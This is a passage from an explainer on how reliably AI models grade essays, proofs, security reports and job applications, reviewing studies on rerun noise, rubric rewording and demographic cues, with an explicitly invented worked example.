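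On the biographies, however, such direct refusals were in the minority. Uyar presented every pair in both orders and found that Llama's preference depended on the order in 94.4% of cases, compared with 29.2% for Qwen. Order can't explain the whole drop from the first row's measure to the second's, because Qwen's results still fell by 21.7 points in tests where it answered consistently in both orders.

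A firmer instruction to follow the criterion raised Qwen's success under all four versions from 49.8% to 67.0%, but lowered Llama's from 21.7% to 13.2%. With that instruction, Llama chose the biography listed first 99.4% of the time. So a teacher who adds "follow the rubric exactly" to a prompt can't assume the model will follow it.

A model that responds weakly to changes in a rubric may also respond weakly to changes in the answers it judges. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from 2024, on medical conversations. When they reversed the criterion, the model's verdict reversed for only 16.8% of answers written by Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. When they kept the criterion and replaced an answer meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it, the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of pairs. The ideal rate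 may be somewhat below 100%, since an answer that never mentions a dose fails both a criterion that asks for the right dose and one that asks for a wrong dose. But the model clearly responded poorly to both kinds of change.

### A worked example with two models

The following numbers are invented. Two models, A and B, mark 100 essays with the rubric from the bus essay and a pass mark of 7 out of 10. Each prompt includes the note "The writer is a Black girl". The models then mark all the essays again under four conditions:

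- a rerun, with nothing changed
- a rewording of the rubric
- a substantive rubric change, in which spelling no longer counts and its 2 points go to the claim
- a demographic swap, in which the note says "a white girl"

The researchers choose essays for which the substantive change should reverse the result. The bus essay qualifies because its score rises from 6 to 8, so it now passes. An essay with 2 points for its claim, 3 for its evidence and 2 for its spelling also qualifies, because its score falls from 7 to 6 and it now fails.

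| Change | Results that should change | Model A: changed | Model A: minus rerun | Model B: changed | Model B: minus rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | 0 | 2 | – | 8 | – |
| Rewording | 0 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Substantive rubric change | 100 | 20 | 18 | 78 | 70 |
| Demographic swap | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 12 |

The rerun rates are realistic. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that identical reruns changed about 6% to 8% of verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3% from Claude Haiku 4.5, both 2025 models.

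*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) also subtracts the rerun rate when testing models that judge whether an AI agent broke a written safety policy. Rewording the policy changed 7% to 9% of verdicts from GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, but rerunning the judge with the original wording changed 6.8%. The average excess was 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

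In the invented example, Models A and B both have an excess of 2 changes after subtraction, which could easily be chance with only 100 essays. Model B has more changes in total, 10 against 4, because it is noisier, and there is no sign that wording affects it more.

Model A would do very well on a test of stability, since it keeps 96% of its results after a rewording and 97% after a demographic swap. But it changes only 20 of the 100 results that the new rubric should reverse. It is close to the judge that never changes its results, so it is of little use to a teacher who wants essays marked by a particular rubric. Its small response to the demographic swap is desirable, but a model that barely responds to anything will pass most bias tests. Researchers can check whether a test would have caught a real bias by planting a known disparity and seeing whether the test detects it.

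Model B follows the rubric much better than Model A but also responds to the student's race. A single invariance figure for rewording and race would hide this, so the two need separate rows. A teacher can deal with some of Model B's faults by leaving out the note about the student and taking the majority result of several runs, but neither step would make Model A apply the rubric.

If we treat the two counts as independent, Model B's excess of 12 has a standard error of about 5, so it is probably not just noise. If 17 of the 20 changed essays went from fail to pass when the writer was changed to white, the model favours white students, but an even split between the two directions would help neither group on average.

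A rerun is also not a sufficient baseline for a demographic swap, because a swap changes the prompt's wording as well as the person's identity. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%. In another experiment, with two Llama 3.1 models from 2024, they found 14 effects of gender or writing style that exceeded the noise between runs, but 12 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase of similar length. For Model B, the researchers should therefore also reword the note without changing the label, for example to "A Black girl wrote this". If that changed 18 results, race itself would account for only about 2 of the 20.

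Subtraction becomes misleading when a judge is very noisy. Suppose a model passes or fails an essay at random, with equal probability. Its result will change half the time on a rerun. If a rewording makes the model pass the essay every time, the result will also change half the time. The difference is zero, although the rewording raised the pass rate from 50% to 100%.

This happens with real models. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had models rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Rewording the instructions changed 33.2% of the ratings from Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, and rerunning the same prompts changed none. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 2026, rewording changed 38.4% and rerunning changed 33.0%. Subtracting the rerun rate from the rewording rate leaves 33.2 points for Llama and 5.4 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore appears about one-sixth as sensitive to wording, though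 its ratings changed more often in both comparisons. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference for any model whose answers to identical prompts match less than 90% of the time. Model B, at 92%, is just above that cutoff.

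## What happens when the rubric changes

Researchers have reworded rubrics for essays, mathematical proofs and security reports, and have also changed their substance. Changing the layout mostly had small effects, but changing the tone and detail sometimes had large ones. Models differed greatly in how much they responded to a new standard.

### Order and labels of the score levels

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score AI-written answers from 1 to 5, using rubrics that described each score. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, and Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small, from 2025. The researchers then listed the descriptions in descending or random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows how closely each model's scores correlated with human scores on 2,001 answers from FLASK,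 a benchmark with 12 rubrics.

| Judge model | Original | Descending order | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Most of the correlations moved by 0.02 or less, and no version of the rubric suited every model. The correlation fell most for Qwen3-8B, the smallest model. Some changes were larger on Vicuna Bench, a set of 320 answers for which GPT-4.1's scores were the standard. Random order lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation there from 0.66 to 0.51, but raised DeepSeek-V3's from 0.43 to 0.51. Scrambling a rubric is unlikely to make it clearer, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

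A correlation can stay steady even when individual scores change, if the scores all shift by the same amount or the changes offset one another. Li and colleagues also compared how often each model gave each score, and found little change except for Qwen3-8B. A large shift in one direction is therefore unlikely for the other four models, but some answers may still have swapped scores.

Adding a sample answer to the prompt had a much stronger effect. When the sample had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other answers similar scores. A sample with a score of 5 didn't have this effect and gave the most accurate results overall. A sample adds information, so this isn't a test of rewording. But a teacher who attaches a middling essay to a rubric could shift the whole class's scores towards that essay's mark.

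### Tone

A rubric's tone seems to matter more than its layout, at least when the tone is negative. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash mark ten American high-school history essays that experts had already marked on a scale of 0 to 6. The models used the official rubric, a version in encouraging language and a version that focused on shortcomings.

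With the official rubric, the models matched the experts' scores about 74% of the time. An encouraging version of the rubric raised the average score by 0.2 points, while a negative version lowered it by 1.2, a fifth of the scale. Gemini reacted more strongly than GPT-4o, marking down middling essays about four times as often.

Ten essays is a small sample, and the negative version may have changed the rubric's meaning as well as its tone. Pol and Xie checked their edits with software that measures how similar two texts are, but it can miss small differences that alter a standard. Suppose "Gives evidence for the claim" in the bus essay's rubric became "Fails to give adequate evidence for the claim". The essay's half-convincing evidence fits both descriptions, so a grader who looks for faults may give a lower mark than one who looks for merits. Human markers might do the same, and having them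 use all three versions would show whether the wording affects the models more than it affects people.

*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that rewording a rubric cut judges' accuracy on other material by up to 27.9%, even though the edits passed standard validation.

### Trait names and full guidelines

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested whether a more detailed rubric produces better marks. They used nearly 40,000 essays, three sizes of Llama 3.1 (2024) and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS (2025). The short prompt gave only the scale and the names of the traits to score, such as grammar or organisation. The long prompt gave the full guidelines, with a description of each score level. For ASAP 2.0, one of the three essay collections, the short prompt gave only the scale, because each essay has a single overall score.

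The full guidelines clarify points that a trait's name leaves open, so they change more than the wording. Comparing the models' scores with human scores still shows whether the guidelines brought the models closer to the right marks. The table shows how each model's average score changed when the full guidelines replaced the short prompt, calculated from the average gaps between model and human scores.

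| Judge model | ASAP 2.0 (one overall score, 1–6) | DREsS (three traits, 1–5) | ELLIPSE (six traits, 1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.22 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.34 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.28 | −0.21 | +0.02 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.34 | −0.18 | +0.12 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.79 | −0.16 | +0.08 |

The guidelines raised all five models' scores on ASAP 2.0 and lowered them on DREsS, so the direction of the change on those two collections depended on the rubric and the essays rather than on the model.

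Kucia and colleagues measured agreement with human markers using quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The guidelines improved agreement for all five models on ASAP 2.0 (from 0.53 to 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B, the most accurate) and reduced it for all five on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, agreement fell for two models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for GPT-OSS 20B.

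The researchers recommend short prompts for scoring several traits, and suggest that long descriptions of different traits interfere with one another. A simpler explanation also fits their results, which is that the guidelines may have helped mainly where they raised the models' low scores. Every model gave lower average scores than the human markers on every collection. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, agreement rose when the guidelines raised the average score and fell when they lowered it.

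If harshness is the main problem, a teacher can correct part of it by marking a few essays and adding the average gap to the model's scores. On ELLIPSE, five essays were usually enough to detect that a model was too harsh, though estimating the gap precisely would take more.

### Fixing an interpretation before scoring

A model that receives the raw rubric with every essay has to interpret it again each time. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a scoring method that fixes the interpretation in advance. A language model first converts the rubric into a checklist of about 20 items, with rules on the evidence each item requires. The program saves the checklist with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change, and uses the same version for every text.

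The judge model then scores each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). It also quotes supporting passages, and the program checks that they appear in the text. A trait's raw score depends on the share of available points earned. If the checklist had five items on evidence and the bus essay got 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, it would earn 5 out of 10 points. Finally, a statistical model fitted to 200 texts with human scores converts the results to the human scale and matches their spread to that of the human marks.

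Hong and colleagues tested RULERS and four other methods with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, on two essay collections, a set of summaries and a set of short texts written from data. They gave each method the original rubric, a version in reverse order and a paraphrase. In their example, the reversed version starts with the lowest score instead of the highest, and the paraphrase replaces "completely logical" with "flawless reasoning". Agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady across the three versions with RULERS, but varied more with methods that relied directly on the raw rubric. This difference was smaller for the texts written from data, which had a short, simple rubric.

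It is unclear how much of this steadiness comes from the fixed checklist. The final conversion can remove a tendency to score too high or too low, whatever its cause, and Hong and colleagues found similar but weaker steadiness in another method that adjusts its scores at the end. They also measured how much each part of RULERS contributes to accuracy. Removing the fixed checklist lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.07 on the four tasks, and removing the matching to the spread of human marks lowered it by 0.04 to 0.11.

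Fixing the checklist ensures that every essay is graded on the same questions, but two wordings of a rubric may still produce different checklists because each wording is converted separately. When the researchers converted one rubric for summaries three times, the number of items that required a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. The three checklists therefore required quite different kinds of evidence, even though they came from the same rubric.

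### Two rubrics for the same proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) changed the grading standard itself, whereas all the edits above were meant to leave it alone or spell it out. Seven models graded more than 1,300 university-level mathematical proofs that five AI models had written for 272 problems. The judges were GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025, and DeepSeek-V3 from 2024. They scored each proof 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass.

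The expert rubric follows the conventions of research mathematics, so a proof may use well-known advanced theorems and skip steps that a specialist would find trivial. The course-specific rubric resembles a marking scheme for undergraduates, who must work from textbook definitions and lose marks for using advanced theorems without deriving them. Each problem had its own version of both rubrics. In a problem about counting permutations, the course-specific rubric gives only 0.25 to a proof that relies on advanced algebra without explaining it. The researchers also changed the general instructions for the course-specific rubric, explicitly telling the models to penalise "advanced machinery used without derivation".

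Scores barely changed, and their correlation with human scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67 for GPT-5.2 Pro, from 0.67 to 0.65 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 0.66 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.63 to 0.62 for DeepSeek-V3. The table gives pass rates for three judges. A "flawed" proof is one that human experts did not pass. The overall pass rates under the course-specific rubric are estimates based on the judges' error rates and the human pass rate of 67.7%.

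| Judge model | All proofs passed: expert rubric | All proofs passed: course-specific | Flawed proofs passed: expert rubric | Flawed proofs passed: course-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | about 68% | 39.6% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | about 71% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | about 89% | 74.8% | 72.1% |

All three judges became slightly stricter, with DeepSeek-V3 changing the most and Llama 4 Maverick the least. Of the other judges, Grok 4 passed 39.4% of the flawed proofs under the course-specific rubric, Gemini 3 Pro passed 41.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 41.5% and Qwen 2.5 Max passed 59.5%.

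Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that a model's existing standard for a good proof largely overrides its instructions. However, the human experts graded only under the expert rubric, so nobody knows how far the scores should have moved. A judge that applied the course-specific rubric perfectly would also agree less with the experts, because it would be using a different standard, so the small falls in correlation do not by themselves show failure. Under the course-specific rubric, DeepSeek-V3 failed 16.1% of the proofs that experts had passed, up from 12.3% under the expert rubric. This does not by itself show that the model was too harsh, because some of those proofs may have used theorems that the course-specific rubric forbids.

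The correct shift could be small, because the two rubrics often reward the same things. In a problem about paths through a graph, both give full marks for the same induction argument, in nearly the same steps. The course-specific rubric is also not always stricter. In the permutation problem, a solver can try to pair permutations that cancel out. If the pairing is undefined in some cases but easy to repair, the course-specific rubric allows 0.75, while the expert rubric lists a poorly defined pairing at 0.5.

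Gonzalez and colleagues could find out how sensitive the judges are to the rubric by having experts regrade a sample of proofs under the course-specific version, especially proofs that use a forbidden theorem. Without those expert marks, readers can't tell whether the judges ignored the new rubric or applied it to the few proofs it affected.

### Checks that correct reports fail

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers had three of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, judge reports on the security of simulated cloud-computing systems. They had planted the security problems, so they knew that 24 of the 72 reports were correct and that the other 48 each had one flaw. In most conditions the judge answered a list of yes-or-no checks, and a single "no" failed the report.

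| Standard for passing | Correct reports passed |
|---|---|
| The judge's overall verdict, without a checklist | 100% with every judge |
| Six checks written by a researcher | 96–100%, depending on the judge |
| Twelve checks written by Opus | 0–4%, depending on the judge |
| Top score on a general scale from 1 to 5 | Haiku 12.5%, Sonnet 56.2%, Opus 79.2% |

Replacing the researcher's checks with Opus's lowered the pass rate by more than 90 percentage points, whereas changing the judge moved it by only about four. Opus's checks included requirements that were not in the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access, though they were not harsher in tone.

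Long checklists also fail good work because small error rates add up, even when each check seems reasonable on its own. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct reports will pass all ten.

To find the checks responsible, the researchers used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. Imagine adding the checks to a rubric one at a time in random order. The report fails as soon as the first check with a "no" is added. If *F* is the set of checks with a "no", each of them is equally likely to come first, so

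responsibility of a check = 1 ÷ |*F*| if it is in *F*, and 0 otherwise.

If a correct report fails two checks, each check gets half of the responsibility. Adding these shares over all the correct reports shows how many wrongful failures each check accounts for. On a larger set with 36 correct reports, the 72 checks written by a researcher accounted for one wrongful failure in total, while the 92 checks in another rubric by Opus accounted for 34.

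A rubric also affects which faults the models penalize. When the researchers asked for an overall verdict without a checklist, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a security problem, Haiku passed 83.3% of them, and Opus passed 75.0%. The prompt contained no instruction to check whether the report was complete.

*RubricRobustness*, by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, found a similar gap when it altered the responses being graded and kept the rubrics fixed. The researchers negated sentences, deleted them or added irrelevant ones in responses from two benchmarks, HealthBench and WildBench. Scores fell steeply as they negated more sentences, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often had to involve over 35% of the sentences before the score fell by 25%. This suggests that these benchmarks have few criteria that penalise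 padding, though it is not evidence about rewording rubrics.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge's own standard overrides the rubric, while Asgari and colleagues conclude that the judge largely applies the rubric it is given. Both could be right about their own experiments, because they changed the rubric in very different ways.

Opus's checks required things that correct reports usually lacked, so nearly every correct report should have failed them, and the judges were right to change their verdicts. For the proofs, the number of verdicts that should have changed is unknown and may be low. The proof decisions are also harder. A judge can see whether a report recommends disabling anonymous access, but needs mathematical judgment to decide whether a theorem is too advanced for a course and whether the proof derives it adequately.

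The verdict also depends on how the judge's answers are combined. Asgari and colleagues fail a report if the judge answers "no" on any requirement. When they allowed one "no" per report under a rubric written by Opus, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%, even though the judge's answers stayed the same. The judges in *QEDBENCH* instead gave each proof a single score, so a judge with a good overall impression could overlook a broken rule.

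Asgari and colleagues saw something similar on RAGTruth, a set of texts that people had checked for claims not found in their sources. The judge passed 41.2% of the faithful texts when it read ten general checks as a checklist, and 75.0% when it read the same checks as one paragraph. The same change made almost no difference with the security reports, perhaps because the checks there left less room for borderline answers.

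The claim that the choice of judge matters little is also based on only three models, all from one company and one generation. Gonzalez and colleagues used models from seven companies, and pass rates under the expert rubric ranged from 72.2% to 90.2%. Even the three Claude models differed widely when the standard was a top score on a general scale. So judges may agree when a rubric consists of questions with visible answers, but apply their own standards when it requires an overall judgment.

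This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it. A direct test would be to ask the seven judges in *QEDBENCH* a single yes-or-no question about each proof, such as whether it uses a forbidden theorem without deriving it. If they answered correctly but their overall scores didn't reflect the answers, the problem would be how they weigh the criteria rather than whether they can apply them.

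### Setting the weights outside the model

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates how models compare answers on individual attributes from how much weight they give each attribute when choosing a winner. In the study, 21 judge models chose the better answer in each of 50,013 pairs and separately compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two models whose answers depended heavily on the order of presentation. The judges seem to have detected many of the same differences but weighted them differently. Agreement was lower on some very important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%).

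The researchers then set the weights themselves, with the formula

probability that answer A wins = *σ*(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …),

where each *d* records which answer has more of an attribute, *w* is that attribute's weight, *b* is a constant and *σ* turns the total into a probability. They chose the weights that best predicted a set of reference choices, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. This method, called reweighting, leaves the judge model and its comparisons unchanged.

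Cao and colleagues compared reweighting with an ordinary rubric on four judges: three Qwen3.5 models from 2026 and Llama 4 Scout from 2025. The rubric listed the six attributes with the largest weights as criteria in the prompt, while reweighting used the formula to combine the judge's comparisons on those six. The table shows how often each judge agreed with reference choices held back for testing.

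| Judge model | No rubric | Rubric with six criteria | Reweighting of the same six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

The rubric helped every model. Reweighting helped three of them more than the rubric did, and helped Qwen3.5-27B equally. But the comparison favours reweighting, which uses numerical weights learned from thousands of examples, while the rubric listed six criteria without weights. A rubric with stated weights, like the bus essay's 4, 4 and 2 points, might have narrowed the gap.

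Better verdicts didn't always mean that a model had adopted the intended priorities. The researchers estimated each model's weights from its choices and measured how closely they matched the target weights, with 100% being a perfect match. With the rubric, the match improved from 51% to 72% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 60% to 74% for Qwen3.5-9B, but only from 70% to 72% for Llama 4 Scout. For Qwen3.5-4B, it fell from 59% to 54%, even though the model's verdicts became more accurate.

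A teacher can use the same idea by asking the model to mark the bus essay's claim, evidence and spelling separately, then adding up the marks in a spreadsheet. If spelling stops counting, the teacher can leave out that column instead of relying on the model to ignore spelling. The separate marks may still be wrong. For example, with the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B marked grammar on ELLIPSE about one point lower than people did, on a scale of 1 to 5.

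### Which models followed the new standard

Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are the clearest examples of models following a changed standard. Asgari and colleagues had Opus review the researcher's checks four times for gaps and ambiguities, and Opus added new requirements, such as advice on how to fix each problem. The share of correct reports that passed then fell from 100% to 5.6% with Haiku as the judge, and from 97.2% to 5.6% with Sonnet and with Opus. All three models applied the revised checks almost identically, including the ones that made the rubric useless.

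GPT-5.2 Pro became slightly stricter under the course-specific rubric, as it probably should have, but it broke the rubric in some cases where the correct score was obvious. Some of the AI models that wrote the proofs had run out of time, leaving only a restatement of the problem and an error message. Human graders always gave these submissions 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, once for "including the correct problem context and formatting", even though it had written the first drafts of the rubrics.

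Llama 4 Maverick is the model most likely to have kept its own standard when the rubric changed. Its pass rate changed least of the three judges in the table, and it still passed 72.1% of flawed proofs under the course-specific rubric. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate changed most, by about four percentage points. Among older and smaller models, Qwen2.5-14B followed an altered rubric far more often than Llama-3.1-8B in Uyar's tests of criterion fidelity.

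These results can't be used to rank companies. The Claude 5.5 models are newer than Llama 4 Maverick and were given much easier questions, and none of these experiments gave both the same altered rubric. Model size doesn't reliably predict performance either, since Llama 3.1 70B agreed with human essay markers more closely than the 405B version did on all three collections.

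## How demographic cues change scores and comments

A judge model can get demographic information about the writer of the bus essay from a stated label, from a name that hints at the writer's background, or from the writing itself, such as mistakes typical of people learning English. On a résumé, a club membership can give the same kind of hint as a name.

Researchers have tested all three while keeping the grading instructions the same. Their results show whether a group gets higher scores on average and how many individual verdicts change. Average scores can stay the same even when many verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

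### Stated labels and written feedback

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) examined comments rather than marks. The Stanford researchers had four models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders, half about compulsory community service and half about a supposed face on Mars. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024. The basic prompt told the model to act as an English teacher helping a student revise. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student is White", and left the essay unchanged.

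They compared how often each word appeared under different labels and kept the words whose frequency showed a statistically reliable difference in more than one model. The table gives some examples.

| Label | Compared with | More common in the comments | Less common in the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | great, excellent, powerful, experience | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | English, vocabulary, verb, family | evidence, argument, reasoning |
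| Asian | White | respect, academic, polished, culture | evidence, claim, unclear |
| Female | Male | love, wonderful, appreciate, empathy | specific, explain, claim, data |
| English language learner | No label | spelling, verb, tense, vocabulary | evidence, argument, reasoning |
| Learning disability | No label | great, let's, easier, shorter | reasoning, analysis, argument |

Black students, girls and students with learning disabilities received more praise. Hispanic students and English learners had their English corrected more often. White students and boys received more criticism of their arguments and evidence, which is the kind most likely to improve a persuasive essay. The researchers also list Black students among those whose English the models treated as deficient, but the word counts give this little support. "Grammar", "spelling" and "correct" appeared less often in feedback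 to Black students than in feedback to white students, although "polished" appeared more often.

To measure the change, the researchers calculated what share of the words in the comments came from a label's 20 most distinctive words, leaving out very common words and words about the topic. The words distinctive of the "Black" label made up 1.04% of the comments when the prompt had no label. Stating that the student was Black raised that share by 1.87 percentage points, and stating that the student was white raised it by 0.35. The 1.52-point difference is the effect of naming one race rather than the other, while the 0.35 suggests that any mention of race has some effect. The corresponding difference was 1.70 points for "Hispanic", 1.11 for "Asian", and 0.93 for "female" compared with "male".

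These figures are averages over the four models. They are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the words from the same comments in which they counted them. The words also depended on the essay topic. Only 24% to 38% of the top words for race and gender were the same for both topics, compared with 63% to 72% for labels about learning needs and motivation, though many of the words that differed were near-synonyms.

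Different feedback isn't always unfair, since an English learner may need more help with verb tenses, but a student's race gives a teacher no comparable reason to say less about evidence. The study didn't test whether any student wrote a better essay after reading the comments. Teachers are unlikely to type a student's race into a prompt, but The Hechinger Report points out that many learning platforms already store detailed information about students, which an AI tool could use automatically. Sparks (2026) reports in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* that the four models commonly underlie classroom tools such as MagicSchool, though the study included none of the newest models.

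### Stated labels and scores

In *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025) tested whether such labels change the grade itself. Models marked solutions to maths and coding problems as right or wrong, and scored essays from 1 to 6. The researchers changed only a line about the student, such as "Camila, Ethnicity: Hispanic". As a placebo, they filled the line with meaningless text such as "XXXXX" to measure how often a verdict changes when the line changes but gives no information about the student.

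The table shows the percentage of items whose grade changed between at least two versions. All four models are from 2024.

| Judge model | Maths: race | Maths: placebo | Coding: race | Coding: placebo | Essays: race | Essays: placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 9% | 14% | 4% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
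| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 0% | 18% | 6% | 10% | 13.3% |

GPT-4o changed its grades much more often than Claude 3 Sonnet or Llama 3 8B on maths and coding, but more than half of its changes in maths could be noise. The researchers conclude that demographic labels consistently had more effect than the placebo, but Gemini's essay scores are an exception. The race test compared four groups, which gives a grade more chances to change than comparing two would, so the placebo is a fair baseline only if it also had four versions. The number of versions may also partly explain why changing the student's gender altered fewer grades (13%, 8% and 10% for GPT-4o on the three tasks).

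The clearest preference between groups appeared in the essay scores. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each scored 13.3% of essays higher with a Hispanic label than with an Asian one, and Claude 3 Sonnet did so for 6.7%. The essay percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that the sample had only 30 essays. If so, these preferences come from four, four and two essays, respectively. The researchers report them as statistically significant, but such small counts are weak evidence of a general preference.

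A stereotype in a model doesn't always produce a matching bias in its grades. When Zhou and Di Eugenio had GPT-4o guess which student had written each of two maths solutions, it attributed wrong answers to Black students 21 percentage points more often than right answers. Yet when it graded identical solutions, its largest racial difference in maths favoured Black students. It gave 8% of solutions a better grade with a Black label than with a white one, though this difference was not statistically significant.

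### Names and interview decisions

When Tan, Phalen and Demszky replaced the labels in the Stanford study with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily, the comments changed in some of the same ways, but the changes were smaller and less consistent. In hiring, however, a name is often the only obvious sign of an applicant's race or gender.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Those companies contacted applicants with distinctively white names roughly two percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real job advertisements and gave each model 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in their names. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.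 A second test compared men with women in 48,048 pairs.

The table shows ten of the 14 models. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the model favoured white or male applicants. The "different decisions" columns, calculated from the paper's counts, give the share of pairs in which only one applicant got an interview.

| Judge model | White minus Black | Different decisions: race | Male minus female | Different decisions: gender |
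|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 | 5.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 | 10.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 | 7.8% |
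| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 | 5.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white and male applicants. No later model did so to a statistically significant degree, and most favoured Black or female applicants by a small margin. The largest gaps were 3.01 points in favour of Black applicants (Llama 3.1 8B) and 5.80 points in favour of women (Claude 3 Haiku).

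A model can have a small average gap and still change many decisions when the name changes. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no racial gap, but it treated the two applicants differently in 1,775 pairs, giving the interview to the white applicant in 871 and the Black applicant in 904. Gemma 4 31B treated them differently in only 547 pairs, but the split was less even (193 to 354), so its average gap was larger. An employer who checked only the averages would prefer GPT-5.4-mini, even though changing an applicant's name was about three times as likely to change its decision as Gemma's.

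We can't tell how many of these changes were due to race. Gao and colleagues treated answers at temperature zero as fixed, but Yorke's reruns of GPT-4.1 showed that they can vary. Results can also shift considerably between runs. GPT-OSS 120B, a 2025 model, chose 13% of applicants for interviews in the race test and 45% in the gender test, which used the same instructions and job advertisements. Replacing one white name with another might change some decisions too. The researchers would need to resubmit identical applications and swap names within a race to separate these causes. Random changes should mostly cancel out in the average gap, so that gap is better evidence of racial bias than the number of changed decisions.

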